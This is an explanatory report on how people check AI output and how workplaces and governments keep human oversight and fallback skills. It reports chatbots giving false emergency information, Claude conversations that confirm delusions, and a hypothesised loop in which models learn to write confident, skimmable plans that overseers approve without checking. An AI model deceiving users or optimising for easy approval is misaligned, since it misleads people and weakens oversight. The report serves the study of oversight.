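Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) provides the best record of whether people check AI summaries against their sources. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their browsing, which included 68,879 Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

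The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "how", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg might not have clicked a link even without a summary. Pew also had to infer which pages had summaries by running the same searches again in April.

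The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, so it is better evidence that people rarely check the sources behind a summary. The figure may be slightly too low, because Pew recorded at most three sources per summary.

Chatbot users describe themselves as more careful. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users (4 ÷ 9) regularly click through.

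Pew's 1% and the Reuters Institute's four in ten measure different things. Pew counted clicks on all kinds of searches, while the institute asked people about their news habits. People who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in it, and the institute warns that they may also remember their habits as better than they are.

Chatbot users who click through to a source are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news. That is encouraging, but a third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a news source is reliable, and so rely on the chatbot to assess sources they could have used to check its answers.

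Google's design may reduce the problem in an emergency. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its AI summaries for some searches, particularly those about breaking news, and shows original reporting instead. Pew's figures may therefore be a poor guide to what people see in the first hours of a disaster.

### Chatbots in real emergencies

Evidence from actual emergencies consists mostly of individual wrong answers that somebody noticed. On 29 July 2025, authorities in Hawaii issued a tsunami warning at 2.43 pm and kept it in force until after 10.30 pm. While the warning was in force, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told a user that "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after one false claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

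False information can also circulate before any chatbot writes a summary. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-generated videos of huge waves that spread within minutes of the alerts, some of which got millions of views before fact-checkers could respond. The official alerts had reached people's phones directly, so those who received them didn't need a chatbot to learn of the danger, although Grok could still have persuaded them that it was over.

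The AI Incident Database's *Google AI* page lists a report that, after the American activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, Perplexity and Grok said he was alive and identified the wrong man as the suspect.

People also ask chatbots to explain disasters. After the floods in central Texas in July 2025, while searchers were still looking for the missing, users asked Grok whom to blame, and it confidently named President Trump, citing cuts to the weather service, according to the Arizona Daily Star (2025). Such an answer can affect a society's capacity to adapt by influencing what voters want to change before the next flood, even though it comes too late to affect anyone's escape.

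These cases show that chatbots can contradict an official warning while it is in force, but not how many people believed the wrong answers or what they did next.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

People can also come to believe something false through a long conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form inaccurate beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

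One Claude model first removed conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
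| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The AI usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected. For example, it told some people that ordinary events proved they were under surveillance.

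The users' ratings matter most for oversight. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message they regretted, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

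We would expect this if people can recognise an action they regret more easily than a false belief. It suggests that a company can't rely on user ratings to find conversations in which Claude misled someone. However, people who rate conversations aren't typical users and may be the ones with the strongest reactions.

In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed, people became more willing to discuss personal crises, or different people started giving ratings.

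### The limits of a company studying its own product

Anthropic chose what to measure, used its own models to measure it, and sells the product under study. It also published results unfavorable to the product, and two of the four authors were at outside institutions. *Who's in Charge?* is listed as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Conference reviewers can assess the method without being able to read the conversations.

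More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would pass the test on every conversation that people hadn't rated "severe".

Small error rates also matter when cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs. The study may also miss cases, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations and users who regret something may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

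Later in 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) says it could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. A Stanford University group found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it produced.

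This reassuring evidence that people direct the work relies on the same kind of measurement. The outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Outside groups can correct for a company's choice of questions, but they can't detect misclassified conversations because nobody is allowed to read them.

### When workers say they think critically

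In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their own thinking and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. All the workers used such tools at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the AI's answer reported more. Akgun and Toker (2026) report in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that general trust in AI made no significant difference. So a worker's confidence about the particular task seems to matter more than her general attitude to AI.

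The workers also reported putting less effort into gathering information and more into verifying it, and less into carrying out tasks and more into overseeing them, according to the summary in *Who Thinks First?* (2026). If that is typical, many office workers are becoming overseers without being formally given that role.

The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. Workers may be confident in AI on tasks that it does reliably, where checking less is a sensible use of time. The survey also doesn't measure how good their thinking was, since a worker who reports checking an answer carefully may still have missed the error. Measuring that would require combining a survey with tests like the laboratory experiments on wrong advice.

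### What a group of experts expects

In 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University asked 386 technology experts about life with much more advanced AI. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key institutions within ten years, and 56% thought it would eventually influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. They worried most about the loss of human agency.

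About half of the respondents expected people to be somewhat to very resilient, while 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Many also wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. Such a population could report being satisfied with AI while losing the habit of questioning it.

The percentages describe only the opinions of the people who answered what the center calls a canvassing. There is no complete list of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, and experts who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such questions. The answers are useful for identifying concerns to investigate, but they don't measure how resilient people are.

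### Why ordinary use is a poor guide to a crisis

Most of the searches Pew studied took place on days when little was at stake. A person who never checks the source of a recipe might well check an evacuation order. She might also try and fail because thousands of others have overloaded the website. A click rate from an ordinary month can't show which is more likely.

Usage records also follow a device or a conversation, while people get information from many places. If someone reads an AI summary and then phones her sister for more information, the record shows only that she didn't click on anything. Claude's records don't show when someone stops asking Claude and turns on the radio.

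They don't measure skill either. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out most deskilling, giving the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They don't count her as disempowered because she can still get where she wants to go, but she has no fallback if the satellite signal fails. The rate of disempowerment on ordinary days can therefore be low even if people have become much worse at performing unaided.

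Self-reports are unreliable because people judge their own awareness poorly, as Endsley's review found for operators, and people who have never had to manage without AI can only guess how they would do. Researchers could test this better by following an announced alert drill and recording when people learned of it, who told them, and whether they could find the official instructions with their usual AI assistant switched off.

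## What workplaces can do to keep oversight effective

An employer can rearrange its staff's work, train them for AI failures and test on the job how they cope with a faulty system, rather than guess from surveys. Few of the measures that researchers and regulators recommend have evidence from workplaces that use AI, so most of the support comes from cockpits, control rooms and airport checkpoints.

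### Designing the work around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring many of these measures together in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper based on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. They criticize developers for telling users of AI agents to "double-check" the results while giving them almost no means of doing so. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces plans and reports faster than she can read them. After enough approval requests, she stops paying attention to what she approves, a problem known as approval fatigue. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

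The paper sums up its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", which overstates the evidence. It relies partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, but studies in Norway and Japan have not found the same decline. It also cites reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence of how well people can supervise an agent. But most of its proposals would make sense even if overseers lost no skill and only got bored.

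Mitchell and colleagues make a more original argument about how developers train AI systems. A tired overseer may approve a weak plan because it reads smoothly, where an alert one would reject it. If a developer counts every approval as a success and trains the next model on it, the model may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, and overseers will then check even less. The paper presents this loop as something that could happen without anyone intending it, but doesn't show that it has happened. The effect would be weaker where developers train on feedback from other AI systems, although people would then have less chance to correct the model.

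Some design proposals slow the overseer down at important moments. The software can prompt her to record her own view before she sees the agent's, though this has had mixed results in experiments. It can also let her choose whether to see the agent's answer at all. Before she approves something consequential, it can display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" It can also hold the agent back until she has verified a particular point, and offer her several options instead of one to accept or reject.

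Other proposals save the reviewer's attention. The agent can finish a self-contained piece of work and then show her the changes together, so she can judge whether they make sense as a whole. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a payment is under the limit.

Users tend to dislike measures that slow them down, as the meal-planning experiment on cognitive forcing showed. These measures also become less effective with repetition. If the same question appears before every approval, people will soon answer it without thinking, so a designer has to save it for a few decisions.

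Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it. Mitchell and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes attention that the overseer is already short of.

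Their proposals include practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. They also propose separating roles so that no overseer benefits from the output she checks. They argue that such measures keep working when an overseer's judgement declines, because the measures don't depend on it at the time. A tired person may not notice that she needs a break, but she can still get one if breaks are scheduled.

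### Practising without the system

Aviation has long dealt with the problem of keeping up manual skills. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. Its safety notice to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when the aircraft gets into trouble. The notice encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low and the airspace doesn't require the autopilot's precision, and to emphasise hand-flying in training and proficiency checks. Airlines have to plan for this because pilots on long flights with extra crew may get few turns at the controls.

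The notice was only advice, and the FAA followed it with another notice in 2017 and guidance on flightpath management in 2022. A separate rule, issued in November 2013, made some practice compulsory. It gave airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots in simulators for several emergencies, including flying by hand without reliable speed readings, which the crew of flight 447 had failed to handle. The effect of the advice is harder to judge. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

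The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble navigating and recognising faults than flying by hand, so hand-flying may not be the skill that most needs practice. Hospitals should likewise have doctors practise diagnosing patients as well as filling in paper charts.

Practice without AI on real cases does harm if the AI system is good. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a service that screens 100,000 women and reads 5,000 of their mammograms without AI to keep its radiologists in practice would find about seven fewer cancers (5 × 1.4). It could avoid most of this loss by running the AI system on the same mammograms afterwards. It could also use old mammograms with known outcomes for practice, which would take only staff time.

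Nuclear power stations use simulators because nobody can rehearse an accident on a working reactor. In the United States, crews train in a replica of a control room, where an instructor can simulate the failure of a pump or gauge. Federal rules require licensed operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Many stations employ more crews than they need to run the reactor so that one can always be in training. As with other kinds of spare capacity, few employers would pay for this unless a regulator made them.

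Simulator training can only cover failures that the simulator's designers have thought of. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pressure in the reactor's cooling system fell while a gauge seemed to show plenty of water. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators' training simulator could not reproduce that combination of readings.

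An office can build a cheap simulator from its own records by giving staff old cases with the AI system switched off or its recommendations altered. A partner at KPMG in India, writing in Business Today, recommends building libraries of cases with planted errors and rotating staff into hands-on work. KPMG sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also advises employers to maintain their staff's "tradecraft and foundational skills", and treats the loss of those skills as a threat to business continuity.

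### Training people who never did the routine work

Practice can maintain a skill only in people who already have it. New accountants used to learn by checking payrolls and contracts, but KPMG expects that within two or three years people will no longer do these routine checks. An executive at the firm says auditing used to rely on putting people on projects and assuming they would have enough experience to be managers after five years. Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* argues that firms must replace this learning "by osmosis" with deliberate training in simulations.

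In the summer of 2026, KPMG brought nearly 1,000 US interns to its training centre in Florida for several days of critical-thinking exercises, according to Globes' *ביקרנו במחנה שבו KPMG מלמדת רואי חשבון לחשוב בצורה ביקורתית*. In one two-hour exercise, groups of interns studied a bakery's accounts, some newspaper articles and a staff chart to decide whether an employee had embezzled money. The owner looked suspicious at first, and so did a bookkeeper who was always the first to arrive and the last to leave. The exercise was meant to teach interns not to settle on a suspect too early.

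That habit is useful for someone who will review an AI system's conclusions, but a two-hour puzzle replaces little of what an auditor learns from years of checking accounts. An auditor who has seen hundreds of ordinary payrolls knows what an ordinary payroll looks like, and an exercise built around a fraud doesn't teach that. To find out whether the training works, KPMG could give some interns the new programme and others ordinary audit work, then test both groups a year later on unfamiliar accounts without AI. Testing them without AI matters because, in the experiment with Turkish pupils, practice scores with an AI tutor were misleading.

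Entrepreneur's *This Common 'Negative Perception' Is Holding Back New Graduates* reports that the head of Deloitte Asia-Pacific says it is hiring record numbers of graduates and spending more than ever on training them, while PwC plans to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years. In *Deloitte*, an article in the Swedish business magazine Chef, a Deloitte personnel executive says replacing a generation of junior staff with AI would be a major strategic mistake, because a firm without successors has nobody to pass its knowledge on to. But accounting firms lose many recruits within a few years, so a firm that trains them well is partly training other firms' staff. PwC could save money now and hire experienced people later, as long as enough of its competitors keep training them.

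### Planting errors to see whether people catch them

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, just as people overseeing a reliable AI system rarely see it fail. Many airports deal with this problem by using threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags during ordinary work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that the screener gets a message if she spots the inserted threat, and another if she fails to spot it in time. If she raises an alarm when nothing was inserted, she gets a message saying so and has to treat the threat as possibly real.

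An employer could test the people who oversee an AI system in a similar way. Suppose the system recommends which insurance claims to pay, and a manager plants 200 wrong recommendations among 10,000 real ones over several months. The reviewers catch 120 of the planted errors.

```
detection rate = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%
standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points
95% interval ≈ 60% ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 53% to 67%
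```

The company now knows that its reviewers miss roughly two in five errors of the kind it planted. It couldn't have learned this from their override rate. Suppose they also overrode 90 of the 10,000 real recommendations, or 0.9%. Very different situations would produce that number:

| Real errors the system made | Errors the reviewers caught | Correct recommendations they changed | Overrides |
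|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 900 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

In the first case the reviewers are perfect, in the second they miss 90% of the errors, and in the third they only do harm. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system and how long they take to respond, because a low override rate or a short response time may indicate that they are approving without checking. But a low or falling override rate may also mean that the system is good or getting better.

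The company can use the planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If all 90 overrides were correct and the reviewers catch 60% of real errors, the system made about 150 errors (90 ÷ 0.6) and the reviewers missed 60. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number missed is between 45 and 79. If a second reviewer finds that 30 of the overrides were mistaken, the reviewers caught only 60 real errors, so the system made about 100 and they missed 40.

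The same method is much less precise for individuals. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors also has a detection rate of 60%, but her 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so it would be unfair to discipline her because a colleague caught 15. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, studies how well such scores measure the performance of airport screeners.

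These calculations assume that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If a manager makes them up, she may choose obvious ones. She could reuse the system's past errors instead, but somebody caught most of the ones on record, so they may also be too easy. To find the errors that everyone missed, she would need an independent expert to re-examine a random sample of approved claims.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find a larger share of rare targets when those targets become more common. In the example, planting raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1.5% to 3.4%. This helps reviewers catch more errors while planting continues, but the company shouldn't expect them to keep catching 60% if it stops. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert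 when targets became rare again, so an employer may not need to plant errors constantly.

Staff may learn to recognise the tests. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports visible flaws in about one in six projected images, which could reveal that the threat wasn't real. The flaws had only a small effect on detection compared with other factors, and airports can reduce the flaws by projecting threats onto bags of moderate complexity. In an insurance office, reviewers might notice that every planted error involves a wrong date. They would then score well by checking only dates, while the manager believed they were checking everything.

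Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer may use them for other purposes, such as deciding bonuses. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose bonus depended on catching planted errors could catch them all by rejecting every recommendation. An employer should therefore also count wrongly rejected recommendations, and use missed tests to decide who needs a break, a different task or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

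Reviewing 200 planted claims at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, a modest amount of time. The larger danger is that someone acts on a planted error that nobody caught. An airport's system can reveal a planted threat immediately, and a hospital would need an equally reliable way to withdraw a false diagnosis before it reached a patient.

### Limiting what one person has to approve

The KPMG partner in Business Today describes a team that used to review 50 decisions a day and may soon face 500. For one reviewer working seven and a half hours a day, that would cut the time per decision from nine minutes to 54 seconds. Review can then turn into approval without anyone deciding that it should. The Straits Times column cites an eight-month study at a US technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but also brought "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making".

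The simplest remedy is to limit how long or how much people review. European Union rules normally allow airport screeners to view a continuous flow of X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes, followed by a break of at least 10 minutes from that task. Researchers have questioned the 20-minute limit. Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, includes a study of hour-long sessions and four months of observations of screeners at work. The right limit for reviewing claims or software code may be quite different.

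If an employer limits how many decisions each reviewer handles, it has to hire more reviewers or leave some decisions unreviewed. Suppose a reviewer can either skim all 500 decisions and catch 30% of the errors, or examine 50 properly and catch 80% of the errors among them. Examining 50 catches more errors only if those 50 contain more than 37.5% of all the errors (30 ÷ 80). A random selection would contain about 10%, so the employer has to know where the system tends to fail. It can't know this for failures nobody foresaw, which is a reason to include a few random cases too.

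Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) considers continuous human oversight of every AI agent impractical at scale. Its framework for agents instead recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints". These include irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. They also include high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. Users can also set their own limits, for example on the size of a purchase.

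The unusual-behaviour category matters because each step in a harmful sequence can look harmless on its own, as the agents' early probes of Hugging Face did. A person who sees an agent's work only at the final, irreversible step may also know too little about the earlier ones to judge it.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. The reviewer may edit a complex plan before approving it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the reviewer to give a written reason for either approving or rejecting. This avoids the problem that Sterz and colleagues see in requiring reports only for overrides.

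The framework includes a case study of CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, for instance by stating that a command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged.

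These choices should reduce approval fatigue, but each has a weakness. A permanent approval spares the user repeated checks, so her safety then depends on the software detecting suspicious commands. An explanation helps a user who can't read the command, but if the agent writes the explanation and misinterprets the command, she will approve a mistake she couldn't have noticed. The case study describes how CodeBuddy works but doesn't report how many dangerous commands its users have stopped.

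### Stopping work without penalty

An overseer who catches an error still has to be willing to act on it. Many oil and construction companies give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. Workers may not use it if they expect to be punished for it. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its owner surveyed the crew. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, 46% of those surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

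Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, calls the opposite condition psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. In a 1996 study, she compared eight hospital nursing units and expected the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. An observer who didn't know the rates found that staff in those units talked openly about mistakes, while staff in units with low rates were afraid of blame. The better-led units had probably reported a larger share of their errors.

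Eight units are a small sample, and the study doesn't show that a manager can create psychological safety by announcing it. Her later study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, which Liu and colleagues rely on, also found a correlation and didn't test an intervention. Still, her hospital result is a warning to anyone who monitors an AI system through staff reports. A department with no reported problems may have a good system or staff who are afraid to report problems, and an employer that gets people to speak up should expect more reports.

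Stopping work has to be safe for the person who does it and cause little disruption. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little, so workers can pull the cord even when they are unsure. A hospital could similarly let any nurse send an AI system's recommendation to a second clinician without having to prove that it is wrong.

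Even people who have the authority to stop a dangerous activity and no reason to fear punishment may let it continue because it seems tolerable, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026. Defaults can help. OpenAI's new rule is to pause after 30 minutes of doubt, and IMDA recommends automatically denying an agent's action when no supervisor can be reached. Such defaults cause delays, particularly at night and at weekends, and people will look for ways around them if false alarms are common.

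Managers also have to listen. Colleen Taylor spoke up about Robodebt, but her superiors carried on. If she could have suspended a doubtful debt until someone independent examined it, she wouldn't have had to persuade them first. Staff can use a right to suspend most easily where the work can continue in some other way. Even with a supportive manager, a nurse will hesitate to switch off an AI system if she believes this would leave patients waiting for hours, unless the ward has practised working without it.

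## What governments can do to keep human capacity in reserve

A hospital can have its staff practise working without AI, but it can't ensure that the country keeps training enough radiologists. In November 2026 the American research organisation RAND proposed that governments build a reserve of critical workers who could keep essential services running if AI systems failed, were attacked or proved less reliable than their makers had promised.

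### A reserve of critical workers

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later that advice looks premature. RAND worries that students and employers will believe such forecasts, which would lead to the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

RAND wants governments to pay for training places, give experienced workers a reason to stay, and have those workers write down and test their procedures. Members of the reserve would periodically renew their certificates and practise the fallback for each automated system. States and cities could begin with pilot programmes to map how people carry out a critical task and what skills it takes, and then design the training.

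RAND would start choosing who belongs in the reserve from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of 55 National Critical Functions, which is meant to stop every profession from declaring itself indispensable. Its examples of people who belong are grid dispatchers, water-treatment operators and emergency clinicians. But the list covers functions rather than jobs, and a single function, providing medical care, involves hundreds of occupations. Professions would therefore still argue over most of the question of who is indispensable.

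The main warning from history concerns COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few introductory courses teach. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefit systems running.

The case shows that training can disappear while the work still matters. It is a weaker guide to AI failures, because no machine had taken over the programmers' work, and the states could have avoided the problem by replacing the old software. The retired programmers were also an unplanned reserve, like the older workers who helped Norsk Hydro run its plants by hand. A government can't rely on retired people for long, because they eventually become too old to help.

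RAND's other example better supports the case for drills. Nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of some weapons materials couldn't reproduce an essential component from the 1970s and 1980s, and rebuilding the capability took substantial investment. Skilled workers learn much of what they know on the job and never write it down, so a manual alone may not be enough.

RAND compares the drills to those of the National Guard, whose part-time soldiers typically train for one weekend a month and about two weeks a year. The Guard shows that people with other jobs can keep up demanding skills if somebody pays them to practise. But it works alongside a full-time army, which develops the training and supplies many experienced recruits. If AI ran the whole grid, the reserve would have no full-time dispatchers to learn from. Governors call out the Guard for floods and fires, while reserve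 dispatchers might wait decades for a real emergency. A dispatcher also has to know a particular grid, which changes as companies add lines and power stations. A reserve would therefore probably need a few people who still do the job by hand as part of their ordinary work.

### What practice costs

RAND doesn't estimate the cost. Suppose a grid company employs 400 operators and wants each to spend 5% of their hours, or about 11 days a year, working without AI. That takes 20 full-time posts (400 × 5%). At $150,000 a year per post, the company would pay $3 million a year.

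This assumes that the operators practise on a simulator and produce nothing. If they do real work by hand but take twice as long, the company loses only half of those hours, or ten posts, plus the cost of any extra mistakes.

The company may also have fewer operators by then. If AI lets it run the grid with 100 people but running it by hand takes 400, practice will keep only those 100 skilled, and the company will be 300 short. It could keep 300 former operators on call and train each of them for ten days a year. That is 3,000 days of training a year, equal to about 14 full-time posts at 220 working days each, not counting any payment for being on call. The former operators would eventually retire too, so the company would have to train newcomers for a job it no longer offers full-time.

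### What the House of Lords committee recommends

The UK has no reserve of this kind, but a parliamentary committee has recommended measures that could support one. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (16 November 2026) concludes that Britain is underprepared for emergencies that happen at once or trigger each other.

The committee wants a law requiring companies and public services to run routine stress tests. *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) lists food, energy, water and pharmaceuticals among the sectors the tests should cover. This could be the most useful recommendation for AI failures, because a regulator could require a hospital to work for a day with its AI systems off. The law would have to let the regulator choose the test, because a company might choose one it was already prepared for, such as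 a flood.

The committee also wants more civilian volunteers and reservists. Williams (2026), in *Are we ready?*, a consultant's summary with the same title as the report, describes a register of volunteers and their capabilities, which could help a council find a retired grid engineer. The committee also recommends expanding the armed forces' gap-year scheme, and LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* reports that this would include young people who are not in work, education or training. These recruits would provide more people to help in a crisis, but not the scarce expertise that RAND wants to preserve.

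The committee asks the government to drop its plan to switch off terrestrial television. The government has promised to keep the service until at least the end of 2034 and is consulting on whether to end it then or in 2044, according to informitv's *Broadcast role in national resilience* (2026). Broadcasts reach people during an internet failure, and they deliver official warnings without a chatbot summarising them first. Most televisions need mains electricity, though, so a battery radio is more useful in a blackout. The government's Be Ready campaign already advises households to have one.

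The House of Lords National Resilience Committee is mostly concerned about attackers using AI. Its summary cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who said that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The summary doesn't mention that essential services might come to depend on AI and lose the ability to work without it. Neither does the list of key recommendations in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), although it calls for more domestic expertise in cyber security and emerging technologies.

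Yet the committee examines other kinds of dependence closely. It notes that nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through UK supermarkets, and that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China. A government could similarly ask how many hospitals or water companies rely on the same AI model or cloud provider.

In a brief first response, the Cabinet Office said it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to a large home defence exercise in 2027 and more than £1 billion for pandemic security, according to London Loves Business' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*. Governments normally give Lords committees a formal reply within two months.

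### Finland and Sweden

The committee visited Finland, which has run national defence courses since 1961. Politicians, executives, senior officials and editors spend several weeks learning how the country would function in a crisis. The committee wants Britain to run a similar course. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency keeps stockpiles and brings companies from the same industry together to plan for disruptions. A levy on energy funds the agency, so it doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money in every budget. Finland also has a large military reserve of former conscripts, whom the armed forces call back for refresher training.

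Sweden has come closer to RAND's proposal. Around the start of 2024, it began to reactivate civilian conscription, first for municipal rescue services and the electricity supply.

Finland's preparations had mixed results in the pandemic. In spring 2020 it could draw on a national stock of protective masks while many countries were short of them. But the agency then spent millions of euros on masks that didn't meet hospital standards, and its head lost his job. Stockpiles and courses for leaders are also little evidence that a dispatcher can still run the grid without AI, so a country that copied Finland would have to add drills to practise this.

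Britain is unlikely to copy the whole system. London Loves Business' *‘The civilian authorities will have to support the military’* reports that Lieutenant General Sir Charles Collins told the committee the government was not pursuing Finnish-style total defence, though he saw room for more voluntary reserve service. Britain could still adopt the courses and the levy, since neither depends on conscription.

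### Measuring what a country could do without AI

A government also needs to know whether its reserve is large enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) proposes measuring a country's resilience to AI risks with indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For cyberattacks, the indicators might measure how much the country relies on digital services (vulnerability), how many security professionals it has (coping capacity) and how many more it is training (adaptive capacity). The framework's prototype also covers chemical and biological attacks.

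Gandhi and colleagues used public data to assess Australia's resilience. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cyber security practices in 2024. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had trained for chemical or biological emergencies in the previous year. The researchers didn't give Australia an overall score, because they had neither defined how much resilience is enough nor collected comparable data from other countries.

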